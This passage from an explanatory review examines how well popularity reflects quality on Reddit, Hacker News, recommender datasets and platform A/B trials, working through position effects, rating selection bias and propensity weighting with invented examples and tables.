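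(votes - 1)^0.8 / (age + 2)^1.8,

with age in hours, and then applied some penalties. A story with 11 votes after two hours is level with one that has about 49 votes after six.

Reddit has since moved further from this design. Social Media Today reports that Reddit now uses machine learning to personalize the home feed in its mobile app.

### Starting on page two

Hacker News shows 30 stories per page, and few readers go past the first page. Stoddard used this to find something close to a randomized experiment. He selected stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three votes, within 30 minutes of submission. These stories had nearly the same ranking score, so their starting positions depended mainly on which other stories were in the ranking at the time.

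| Page where the story started | Median final score | Mean final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 35 | 57 |
| Second | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

Submitting at a quiet hour might make it easier for a post to reach the first page and also change how many people vote. After controlling for the time and day of submission, Stoddard still found that posts that reached the first page received 57 more votes on average.

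Position also affected commenting on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues followed 10,000 posts on r/popular, a feed that shows everyone the same list. They compared posts that had just moved up with similar posts that hadn't. Moving up at least one place raised the rate of new comments by about 8%, and moving up at least five places raised it by about 10%.

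### Separating quality from position

Stoddard defines an article's quality as the score it would get if all articles had equal exposure and readers saw no sign of what others thought. To estimate it, he recorded articles' positions and votes every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014.

Here is an invented example with the votes that two articles gain in ten minutes:

| | At position 10 | At position 20 |
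| --- | --- | --- |
| Article A | 12 | 6 |
| Article B | Never there | 9 |

Article A gets half as many votes at position 20 as at position 10, so position 20 seems to get half as much attention. Article B would then have gained 18 votes at position 10. B's quality is one and a half times A's, although A has twice as many votes in total.

A Poisson regression does this for all articles and positions at once. It treats the votes in each interval as a random count with an average of

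e^(p + q),

where p depends only on the position and q only on the article. The computer picks the values of p and q that make the recorded votes most likely. This works because articles move around, so the data contain the same article at several positions and several articles at the same position.

The full model adds two terms inside the exponent, one for the article's age and one for the logarithm of its current score. Articles tend to sink as they get older, so without the age term the estimated effect of a low position could include fading interest. The score term accounts for the influence the visible score may have on voters. But the effects of score and position are hard to separate, because articles with high scores are usually near the top. In r/news and r/pics, the full model's estimates implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, so Stoddard dropped the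 score term there.

He checked the method by fitting the model to Music Lab's eight worlds and using it to predict downloads in the independent condition, where listeners saw no download counts. The predictions were too low overall but almost exactly proportional to the real figures, which is enough to compare songs.

This was an easier test than Reddit or Hacker News, though. Each song had eight histories in the Music Lab data, and a song that was unlucky in one world might have been near the top in another. An article usually has only one history, so the model has much less data from which to estimate its quality.

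On Reddit and Hacker News, the model explained between 52% and 65% of the variation in votes it hadn't been trained on. This is good evidence that it can predict votes, but weaker evidence that it measures quality. If the model overestimates an article's quality and underestimates how much attention the article's usual positions get, the two errors can cancel out in the predicted votes.

### Quality, score and views

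Stoddard then compared estimated quality with the articles' scores and with their estimated views. These are Spearman correlations:

| | Quality and score | Quality and views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

He had expected a weaker link between quality and score on Hacker News, because users can't vote a poor story off the front page. Poor stories did get relatively more views there than on Reddit, but readers seldom voted for them, so their scores stayed low.

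In all five subreddits, a post's score follows its quality less closely than its views do. We might expect the reverse, because a score depends on both views and quality. One possible reason is that Stoddard discarded observations from the highest positions, where a post might also appear on Reddit's main page. The final scores would then include votes from a much larger audience that the estimates of quality and views leave out.

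The correlations between estimated quality and score are probably all too high, because both figures come from the same votes. If an article happens to get a few extra votes, its score and its estimated quality both go up. The median Hacker News story in the data had 21 votes, and a count of that size typically varies by four or five through chance.

The data also leave out most submissions. Users posted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News during the study, but only about 1,500 reached the main ranking. Including the other 3,500 could strengthen the correlation if they were poor stories that nobody voted for, or weaken it if they were good stories that nobody saw. Stoddard therefore limits his conclusion to articles that got a reasonable amount of attention, and thinks the best article could well be one that is almost unknown.

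### Reposts as second chances

An ignored article can get another chance if someone submits it again. Stoddard cites a 2013 study by Gilbert, which found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted at least once before without becoming popular.

Each submission is something like a new trial of the same item, although the audience may remember the old one. If each submission has an independent 20% chance of taking off, an item submitted four times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Reposting therefore makes an item's eventual success depend less on luck, provided that people repost good items more often.

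Stoddard looked at 61,110 YouTube videos that users had submitted to r/videos in 2012. The average video had 1.5 submissions, but those with more than a million YouTube views averaged 3.6. Among the videos that reached the top 10% of posts by score, 41% of those with more than a million views needed more than one submission to get there, compared with 24% of the rest.

However, YouTube views are a doubtful measure of quality, because YouTube has its own popularity feedback. These figures show that reposts help videos that are already popular elsewhere get noticed on Reddit. Reposts do little for a good video that only a few people have found.

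Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News* gives an extreme example of how much votes for the same story can vary. Someone submitted one story three times in two days. The first two submissions got six votes between them, and the third got 437.

The project proposes ranking stories by their rate, which is the number of votes they get divided by the number expected for their position. In its data, the top story received 10.2% of all votes on the site, the tenth 2.4% and the fortieth 0.4%. If users cast 1,000 votes across the site while a story is in tenth place, it should get about 24. If it gets 48, its rate is 2.

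This method is simpler than Stoddard's regression, but it underrates good stories that spend a long time at the top. The top story gets 10.2% of the votes partly because more people see it and partly because stories that reach the top are usually better, but the method treats the whole 10.2% as the effect of position. The regression avoids this problem in principle by estimating the position's effect and the article's quality together.

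Hacker News relies on human judgment to find neglected stories. Its *FAQ* allows a small number of reposts if a story hasn't had significant attention in the past year or so. In *Show HN* (2021), the site's moderator, dang, also describes a "second-chance pool". Moderators and a few reviewers search old submissions for good stories, and software places them at random on the lower part of the front page. If readers like a story, it rises, and otherwise it drops off. When a user asked how common this was, nine of the 30 front-page stories had come through the pool or a related system of invited reposts. The site started the pool in late 2014, after Stoddard collected his data.

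An earlier trial that mixed random new stories into the front page was "a disaster", according to dang, because most new submissions are poor and readers complained about seeing them. Recommending random items did little harm in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, but Hacker News has far more items that almost nobody wants than the simulation did, so it made sense to have people filter the candidates first.

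### Asking people which image they prefer

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) compared Reddit scores with people's direct preferences. Its online game showed players two images from the same subreddit, with their titles but without their scores. Players said which image they preferred and guessed which had got more votes on Reddit. The guessing was mainly meant to make the game fun.

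Players of the game made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs of images from eight subreddits, or about 50 per pair. An image counts as higher quality than its partner if most players preferred it. Unlike the regression, this measure doesn't use Reddit's votes.

The image with the higher Reddit score won the majority in 68.0% of pairs (±4.6 percentage points). The image with more views on Imgur, which hosted many of the images, won in 64.7%. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit by score and the other was in the bottom half, the higher-scoring image won almost 90% of the time.

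Most of the contests seem to have been close, since individual players preferred the higher-scoring image only 54.0% of the time. When opinion is so evenly divided, the majority of 50 players can easily differ from the majority of all viewers. In the extreme case where 54% of all viewers preferred the higher-scoring image in every pair, Reddit's scores would always match the preference of most viewers, but the majority of 50 players would agree with the scores only about 71% of the time. The 68% may therefore understate how well scores match the preferences of a larger population.

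The players were also not the original voters. Many came from a subreddit about web games, and they judged the images months or years after the votes.

### Two conclusions from similar numbers

The two papers appear to reach opposite conclusions, even though Stoddard worked on both. *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News* describes popularity as "a relatively strong reflection of intrinsic quality" in the abstract of its conference version. Glenski and colleagues call Reddit scores "relatively poor predictors of user preference" except when one image scored far higher than another.

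One paper reports correlations and the other reports how often the higher-scoring item wins, so we need to convert one into the other. Suppose that quality and score, after some rescaling that keeps their order, follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. If their Spearman correlation is r, the chance that the better of two random items also has the higher score is

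1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(2 sin(πr/6)).

The inner term, 2 sin(πr/6), converts the Spearman correlation to a Pearson correlation. For r = 0.54, it is 0.558. Its arcsine is 0.592, and dividing that by π gives 0.188. Adding 0.5 gives a chance of 69%. For r = 0.63, the chance is 72%. Neither paper makes this conversion, so the comparison is our own calculation.

Stoddard's correlations of 0.54 for r/worldnews and 0.63 for r/pics correspond to 69% and 72% agreement. Glenski and colleagues found 68%, and the difference is well within their margin of error. Only Hacker News, at 80%, and r/todayilearned, at 78%, are clearly higher.

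However, the pairs in the game weren't random. Beta testers had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard, so every pair included at least one image from the top quarter of its subreddit. Most pairs also had fairly similar scores. Under the same assumption, we can calculate how much the choice of pairs matters:

| Pair | Agreement if r = 0.54 | Agreement if r = 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- |
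| Two random items | 69% | 72% |
| Both in the top 5% by score | 57% | 59% |
| One in the top 5%, one in the bottom half | 90% | 94% |

The game's result of almost 90% for very unequal pairs is about what a correlation of 0.54 would produce. So even when the correlation sounds fairly strong, scores can be of very little help in telling which of two popular posts is better.

The match is still approximate. Stoddard's correlations cover articles that had already received some votes, while the game's percentiles cover all posts in a subreddit. r/pics is the only subreddit that both papers studied.

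The disagreement is mostly about what people want from the scores. Someone who only looks at the top few posts will usually see better ones than someone who picks at random. But scores alone aren't enough to put a site's most popular posts in the right order. Glenski and colleagues suggest hiding small differences in score, or partly randomizing the order so that early votes have less influence.

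### Other judges of quality

More recent studies often measure quality differently, so their results are hard to compare with earlier ones. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o to rate the helpfulness of answers on Stack Exchange. In eight communities, the Kendall correlation between these ratings and the ranking by votes was only 0.06 to 0.18. If there were no ties, those correlations mean that the votes and the ratings put 53% to 59% of answer pairs in the same order.

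They then corrected the votes for position and for the tendency to follow earlier voters. In their model, the chance that a vote is positive is 1/(1 + e^-x), with

x = q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D).

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its position. The other letters are weights that the model learns. A positive vote raises the estimate of q more if the answer is low on the page or has mostly negative votes, because a positive vote is less likely in those cases.

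After the correction, the correlations with GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, higher than before in seven of the eight communities. In 81% of the 120 largest communities, the corrected ranking matched the ratings better than the votes did. Position and herding therefore seem to account for part of the mismatch. Much of the rest may arise because votes and GPT-4o's ratings reflect different criteria. GPT-4o's input also included the users' comments on each answer, so its ratings weren't fully independent of the community's opinion.

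*Form Without Function*, a 2026 study of Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit whose users are AI agents, concludes that votes there don't reflect quality. It reports that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. These figures aren't enough to establish that conclusion, because the posts that do attract votes could still be the better ones. Even on Reddit, where people do the voting, more than half of the links got at most one upvote, according to an estimate cited by Stoddard.

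For medical videos, accuracy matters more than what viewers like. *Evaluating TikTok and YouTube as patient-education resources on kidney transplantation* (2026) found almost no correlation between a video's likes and its score on DISCERN, a checklist for the reliability of health information. The correlations were 0.10 on YouTube and 0.17 on TikTok, neither statistically significant. For short videos about lupus, *Quality and reliability assessment of systemic lupus erythematosus related health information* (2026) found a correlation of -0.23 between likes and DISCERN scores, but 0.02 between likes and a rating of overall quality.

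*Assessing the accuracy and educational value of YouTube videos* (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between views and DISCERN scores for 36 videos about an anaesthesia technique. But the correlation was -0.01 between views and the same videos' scores on the JAMA criteria, which check whether a source names its authors, references, dates and funding.

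## Film, music and video records: estimating quality from ratings and random exposure

On Reddit and Hacker News, everyone who opened a list saw the same order, so a regression on position could partly separate an article's quality from its exposure. A film or music service shows each person a different list and aims each item at the people most likely to enjoy it, so its records contain little evidence of how other people would have reacted to that item. Researchers have tried to make up for this by using ratings and the timing of choices, or by having a service show items at random. Each of these records comes from a single history, so none can show how much the rankings would vary between runs.

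### Popular items don't have much better ratings

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* that popularity reflects both quality and conformity, the tendency to choose what others have chosen. They measure an item's popularity by counting its recorded choices and use its average rating to check its quality.

They first sorted items into 30 groups by popularity. In many datasets the more popular groups had higher average ratings, but in a considerable share of them the link was weak or negative. They then compared individual items, using Kendall correlations:

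| Data | Average rating and popularity | Average rating and learned quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Douban films | 0.038 | 0.127 |
| Amazon CDs | -0.065 | 0.104 |
| Ciao reviews | -0.034 | 0.081 |

Popularity is almost useless for guessing which of two items has the higher average rating. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.038 means that the more popular of two films had the higher average rating in 51.9% of pairs. For the CDs, the figure is 46.8%.

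The group averages can still rise with popularity, because the groups cover equal ranges of popularity rather than equal numbers of items. When most items have few ratings, nearly all of them fall into the lowest group, and the other 29 groups contain only the more popular ones. The Kendall correlation counts every pair of items equally, so it mostly reflects obscure items. The averages for these items are also based on few ratings, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

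An item's ratings were often lower when it was more popular. Zhao and colleagues correlated each item's ratings with the number of times people had chosen it in the previous six months. Of the correlations that chance could not easily explain, a large proportion were negative. They attribute this to conformity, since people may choose a fashionable item against their own taste.

A change of audience would have the same effect. Suppose a film's first 1,000 viewers are fans who give it 4.5 stars on average, and the service then recommends it to 9,000 other people, who give it 3.5. Its average rating falls as it becomes more popular, even if no viewer knows what the others chose.

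Their model, TIDE, uses timing to separate quality from conformity. It scores an item for a user at a given time as

tanh(q + c) × ln(1 + e^m),

where q is the item's quality, which never changes, c is conformity, and m is how well the item matches the user, as in matrix factorization. The function tanh squeezes positive numbers into the range from 0 to 1. Each past choice adds to c, but its contribution fades with age.

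When TIDE makes recommendations, it sets c to 0. Suppose film A has a q of 0.3 and a c of 0.9, film B has a q of 0.6 and a c of 0.1, and both match the user equally well. With conformity included, the first factor is 0.83 for A and 0.60 for B. Without it, the values are 0.29 and 0.54, so B ranks above A.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues ranked the items that each user later rated and counted how many of the top three got a high rating. On Douban, the share was 44.2% for plain matrix factorization, 39.2% for TIDE with conformity left in and 46.5% with it removed. On Ciao, giving every item the same q worked about as well as learning separate values.

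The split seems useful, but q captures whatever keeps an item steadily popular, which isn't necessarily quality. If a service recommended a film at the same rate for years, that would raise its q too. The conformity term also captures any burst of exposure, whether or not people were following the crowd. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) also learns a quality value for each item, and lets the effect of popularity vary between users and over time. But it tests its model by predicting future clicks, which depend on exposure as well as taste.

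### Who ends up rating a song

Average ratings are a poor standard for judging any of these methods, because the people who rate an item aren't a random sample. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured this bias on LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service that let listeners shape what it played by rating songs. In 2006, they gave listeners 30-second clips of ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000 and asked them to rate each song.

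Listeners gave four and five stars far less often to randomly chosen songs than to the songs they rated in ordinary use. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the listeners hadn't simply become stricter.

Listeners also choose which songs to rate. In the accompanying survey, 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Low ratings are scarce in ordinary records, probably because people seldom hear songs they hate, since both they and the service avoid them. If the survey answers are accurate, a reluctance to rate bad songs can't explain the scarcity.

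An invented example shows how far this can distort an average. If all 10,000 users of a site rated every album, a harsh noise album would get five stars from 500 of them and one star from the other 9,500, while a pleasant pop album would get four stars from 9,000 and three from the rest. The recommender is good at finding the noise album's fans, so 400 fans and only 100 other people hear and rate it. A random half of the users hear the pop album.

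| | Average on the site | Average if everyone heard it | Users who would give it at least four stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise album | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Pop album | 3.9 | 3.9 | 90% |

The noise album has the higher average even though nearly everyone would dislike it. A better recommender makes this worse because it shows the album to fewer of the people who would give it one star.

Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, found that high ratings go disproportionately to popular items on Goodreads, MovieLens, Google Local and Yelp. This link between popularity and ratings is clearer than the one Zhao and colleagues found when comparing individual items, perhaps because the study left out items with very few ratings on three of the four sites. The paper's proposed correction replaces each rating with its percentile among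 the same item's ratings, which gives less popular items more exposure. But if a popular book has high ratings because it is good, the correction would remove a real difference in quality along with the bias.

### Weighting ratings by their chance of being on record

Inverse-propensity weighting is meant to correct for this selection. A propensity is the probability that a given user's rating of a given item is recorded. The method divides each recorded rating by its propensity, much as dividing by exposure corrected the choice counts of items A and B on the one-item site. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues use it to train and evaluate recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016).

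For the noise album, a fan's rating has a propensity of 400/500, or 0.8, and anyone else's has a propensity of 100/9,500, or about 0.01. Each fan's rating therefore stands for 1.25 people and each other rating for 95. The estimated average is

(400 × 5 × 1.25 + 100 × 1 × 95) / 10,000 = 1.2,

which is exactly right.

It's right because the propensities reflect who heard the album. According to *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), the most widely used model of popularity bias calculates propensities from an item's popularity. That model would give every rating of the album the same propensity, 500/10,000, leaving the estimate at 4.2.

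In one of their two methods, Schnabel and colleagues instead let the propensity depend on the rating itself. Suppose five-star ratings make up 40% of ordinary ratings but 10% of ratings of random items, and the records cover 1% of all user-item pairs. A five-star opinion then has a 0.4 × 0.01/0.1 = 4% chance of being recorded. If one-star ratings make up 10% of ordinary ratings and 50% of random ones, a one-star opinion has a 0.2% chance, so each recorded one-star rating counts 20 times as much as a five-star rating. The method needs a small sample of random ratings to estimate the percentages for random items.

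The weights are largest for groups in which the smallest share of people rated the item. If only two non-fans had rated the noise album, each would stand for 4,750 people. Changing one of those ratings from one star to five would raise the estimated average by 1.9 stars.

A common way to limit this is to set a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.05, each of the original 100 non-fans stands for 20 people instead of 95. If we divide by the total weight, 2,500, the estimate becomes 1.8. It varies less from sample to sample, but it's now too high.

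If no non-fan hears the album, there are no one-star ratings to weight. The original formula then gives 2,500/10,000, or 0.25 stars, which is lower than any possible rating. Dividing by the total weight instead gives 5 stars. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every user has at least some chance of rating every item. A greedy recommender violates this assumption, and the records contain no ratings for the items it never shows.

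The method can work very well when the propensities are right. Schnabel and colleagues filled in a MovieLens table artificially, so they knew every rating, then revealed 5% of it with known probabilities. One set of predictions was off by 0.102 stars on average and another by 0.026. Unweighted estimates from the revealed ratings put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173, making the worse predictions look better. Weighting gave the correct figures for both.

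On real data, weighting matrix factorization reduced its average squared error on random items from 1.89 to 0.99 for Yahoo's songs and from 1.20 to 1.09 for Coat's coats. The Yahoo weights used 5% of the random ratings, so some of that gain comes from information the ordinary model didn't have. Few services have a sample of random ratings, and Chen and colleagues describe checking exposure propensities as an open problem.

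### Random and nearly complete exposure

Showing items at random makes the propensities equal, so no correction is necessary. Here are three datasets with random exposure and one, KuaiRec, with nearly complete exposure:

| Data | Users | Items | Ratings or viewings | Average per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 songs | 54,000 | 54 |
| Coat | 290 | 300 coats | 4,640 | 15 |
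| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 videos | 1,186,059 | 156 |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 | 3,327 videos | 4,676,570 | 1,406 |

Yahoo! R3 comes from the LaunchCast study. Marlin and colleagues used only songs with at least 500 earlier ratings, so the data can't show how people would react to songs that almost nobody has rated.

For Coat, Schnabel and colleagues asked people hired through Mechanical Turk to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a simulated online shop. Each person then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. There are too few random ratings to measure one coat's quality well. If ratings of a coat have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the average of 15 ratings has a typical error of 0.3 stars. The random ratings are more useful for testing recommenders across all the coats. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) reports a large gap on Coat between evaluations that use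 self-chosen ratings and those that use random ones.

In *BPL* (2025), a model trained on ratings of items that users chose themselves predicted most accurately for user-item pairs that resembled its training data. These pairs tended to involve popular items and users who prefer popular items.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, collected random viewings from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks, each list of recommendations had a fixed chance of having one video swapped for a random one from a pool of 7,583, without the user knowing. From more than 200,000 users, the researchers kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, so heavy users are probably overrepresented. If 30% of viewers like a video, an estimate of that share from 156 viewings has a typical error of 3.7 percentage points. This is precise enough to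 compare popularity with quality across the pool, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, built a table of users and videos from the same app that is 99.6% full. They selected a group of users and a set of videos that those users had already watched many of, and the app then spent 15 days showing them the ones they had missed. A video counts as liked if the user watched it for more than twice its length in total.

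The researchers acknowledge that selecting videos many people had already watched favours popular ones. They checked that the videos resembled the rest of the platform on six features, such as the type of background music, but did not check popularity. Islam and colleagues treat KuaiRec, Coat and Yahoo! R3 as unbiased test sets. *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025) uses KuaiRec more carefully, ranking only the 3,327 fully exposed videos in its tests.

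A full table can also be used to test how missing cells distort comparisons between recommenders. The KuaiRec researchers compared eight recommenders on versions of the table with between 10% and 90% of the cells visible. In one set, the k-th most popular video's chance of staying visible was proportional to 1/√k. A plain popularity chart scored well when few cells were visible and worse as more appeared, although the users' preferences never changed. Estimating the hidden cells with a model that accounts for exposure solved only part of the problem.

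*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) has language models judge the missing user-item pairs instead, then measures whether this makes a recommender's accuracy score depend less on the popularity of the items it recommends. A weaker dependence would be consistent with less bias, but random judgments could also produce it. Comparing the judgments with people's own ratings of randomly chosen items would be a better test.

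### When following the crowd works

Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, worked out when a popularity chart is a good way to recommend. They define popularity as an item's number of positive ratings, and the quality measure is the share of all users who like it. Before giving a positive rating, a user has to discover the item, like it and decide to rate it. Popularity is therefore proportional to

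(share of users who like the item) × (chance that a user who likes it has rated it).

If the second factor is the same for every item, the chart is in order of quality. Otherwise it may not be. Suppose 60% of 10,000 users would like film A and 40% would like film B:

| Chance that a user has rated the film | Positive ratings, A and B | Positive share of ratings, A and B | Which measure puts A first? |
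| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for those who like it, 2% for the rest | 600 and 400 | 88% and 77% | Both |
| 2% for A and 10% for B, whatever the user's taste | 120 and 400 | 60% and 40% | Positive share only |
| 2% for A; for B, 10% for those who like it and 1% for the rest | 120 and 400 | 60% and 87% | Neither |

The chances in the first row depend only on taste. Cañamares and Castells prove that both measures then give the best possible ranking for a list that is the same for everyone, even if people mostly rate films they dislike, provided this tendency is the same for every film. In the second row, heavy advertising for B could explain the difference. Cañamares and Castells prove that the positive share, their simplified version of the average rating, still ranks films correctly in this case.

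The third row resembles a personalized recommender that promotes B to its likely fans. When exposure depends on both the item and the user's taste, any outcome is possible, so Cañamares and Castells drew all the probabilities at random 10,000 times and averaged the results. Ranking by popularity was only slightly better than recommending at random, and ranking by average rating was better than ranking by popularity.

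An ordinary test on ratings held out from the same records wouldn't reveal the problem. In the second row, 4% of users have recorded a positive rating of B and only 1.2% have recorded one of A, so recommending B looks more accurate. Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation*, show that measures based on disliked recommendations tend to penalize popular items instead. This makes sense, because an item with many ratings usually has more recorded dislikes too.

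Cañamares and Castells also tested the theory on people. They took about 1,000 random tracks from the music service Deezer and assigned roughly 100 to each of about 1,000 paid participants, who listened to each track and said whether they liked it and whether they had heard it before. The researchers used the answers about tracks people already knew to approximate a normal service's records, and the full set of answers to measure what people really liked.

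On the records of known tracks, recommending by popularity looked much better than recommending at random. On the full answers, its top recommendation was slightly worse than random, and ranking by average rating did better. Of two versions of a nearest-neighbour recommender, the one that favours popular items did better on the known tracks, while the one that favours highly rated items did better on the full answers.

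Recommending by popularity can be worse than recommending at random, partly because recommenders leave out items a user has already rated. Suppose 50 of 100 people would like a song, and 40 of those 50 have already rated it, along with five of the others. Only 10 of the remaining 55 people (18%) would like it, so a new song that 30% of people like would be a better suggestion. Still, a popularity chart gives nearly everyone the same first suggestion, so the worse-than-random result depends on very few tracks. The comparison with the average rating is stronger, because it also holds for the top ten.

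### One average for people with different tastes

Even a perfect measurement of average quality leaves out the differences between users. Suppose a site has 600 pop fans and 400 jazz fans, and these shares of each group like four songs:

| Song | Pop fans | Jazz fans | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Q | 70% | 5% | 44% |
| J | 10% | 90% | 42% |
| K | 5% | 70% | 31% |

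If the site shows every song to everyone, popularity follows the last column, and its Kendall correlation is 1 with both average quality and the pop fans' preferences. For the jazz fans' preferences it's -0.33, because the popularity ranking puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order.

Now suppose the site shows each person only one song, the one their group likes best. This satisfies 90% of users, compared with 58% if everyone gets P. 540 people choose P, 360 choose J, and nobody chooses Q or K. J is now more popular than Q, although Q has the higher average quality. The Kendall correlation drops to 0.5, counting the tie as neither agreement nor disagreement, even though the recommender is better.

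A high correlation between popularity and average quality is therefore a reason to show a popularity chart to a new user, but not to a known jazz fan. A low correlation doesn't prove that personalized recommendations are bad. Zhao and colleagues' correlation of 0.038 for Douban supports even weaker conclusions, because each film's average rating comes from a different, self-selected group of viewers.

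One of Yahoo's news datasets has 45.8 million random showings of 271 articles, or about 169,000 per article, which is enough to measure overall click rates very precisely. But it has no user identities, so researchers can't use it to follow one reader's preferences across articles or to judge recommendations for individuals.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) discusses measures that compare the popularity of a user's recommendations with that of the user's past choices. One sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and compares each group's share of the recommendations with its share of the past choices. This measures the size of the mismatch but not its direction, so recommendations that are too popular can get the same score as ones that are too obscure.

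Past choices also depend on what earlier recommenders showed, so a user may have a history full of hits without especially liking hits. KuaiRec largely avoids this problem for its 3,327 videos because nearly every user saw nearly all of them. For each of the 1,411 users, researchers could use it to calculate a separate correlation between popularity and liking.

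## Randomized trials on working platforms

Kuaishou's random showings measured how people reacted to particular videos, but not how a different recommender would have changed which videos became popular. A platform can study that with an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to two versions of its service and compares what they choose. The trials in this section measure how concentrated those choices are, or how many little-known items gain an audience, but none estimates quality separately from popularity.

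### Recommendations compared with none

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week trial on the Canadian website of a large retailer in August 2013. One group of shoppers saw a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", another saw one headed "People who purchased this item also purchased", and a control group, 77% of the 1,138,238 users, saw neither. Both panels used collaborative filtering.

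The measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient of purchases across subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. Here are five of the site's 16 departments:

| Department | No panel | "Also viewed" | "Also purchased" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toys | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Home and pets | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Sports | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Grocery | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Apparel | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

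Purchases were more concentrated in 15 departments with the "also purchased" panel and in 12 with the "also viewed" panel. Seven and four of these differences, respectively, were statistically significant. Lee and Hosanagar got similar results when they compared groups of equal size, a useful check because a small group can look more concentrated when chance leaves many subcategories without a sale. Across the whole site, the "also purchased" panel raised the top subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2% to 5.6%.

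Purchases per user were about 5% higher with either panel. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that less popular subcategories lost market share but still sold more than they would have without recommendations. However, in their data for the "also purchased" panel, the less popular half of the subcategories had 3.9% of purchases in the control group and 3.2% with the panel. A 5% rise in total sales is too small to offset that drop, so these subcategories would have sold roughly a tenth less. But the drop in share wasn't statistically significant, so it's unclear whether their sales rose or fell.

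The feedback loop probably contributed little to these results. The retailer updated its recommenders every three days, but they started with 60 days of earlier records, and the trial lasted only two weeks. Lee and Hosanagar don't report whether each group's recommender learned only from that group. If the recommenders learned from everyone, only about one in eight users in the new data had seen the "also purchased" panel, so most of the extra concentration must have come directly from showing the panels.

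### Recommendations compared with a popularity chart

A trial at Spotify, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite effect on concentration. It included 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen suggested ten podcasts to each of them. In one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on the subscriber's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

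Personalization increased podcast plays by 28.9%, from about 0.077 per user to 0.099. It also reduced the Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts from 0.69 to 0.64, so listening was less concentrated on the most popular ones.

However, each person's own listening became less varied. Holtz and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, which multiplies each podcast category's share of a person's plays by the natural logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is 0 for someone who plays only one category and 0.69 for someone who divides their plays equally between two. Average entropy among listeners was 11.5% lower with personalization. Part of that gap could be because personalization attracted many additional listeners, who may have had narrower tastes. But Holtz and colleagues estimate that entropy also fell by 0.07 among people who would have listened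 with or without personalization.

The Spotify researchers suggest several reasons why their results differ from the retailer's, including the algorithms, the setting and the measure of diversity. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because the results also differ when both trials use the Gini coefficient. The control groups seem a more likely reason. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a popularity chart. The same personalized recommender could easily concentrate choices more than no recommendations would, but less than a chart would.

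Spotify chose all the podcast recommendations before the trial and never updated them, so the experiment had no feedback loop. The effects faded quickly once the trial ended. But Spotify then removed the recommendations for a while and later gave everyone the personalized version, so the fading doesn't show what would happen if two groups kept getting different recommendations.

### Replacing some of the hits

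The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tested a correction for popularity bias on its streaming service, which Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, describe. Half of the users got films from the usual collaborative-filtering system. For the other half, the service reordered that system's results to maximize

(1 - λ) × relevance - λ × mismatch,

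where the mismatch is the difference between the mix of popular and less popular films on the list and the mix in the user's history. They set λ to 0.9, which gives the mismatch most of the weight.

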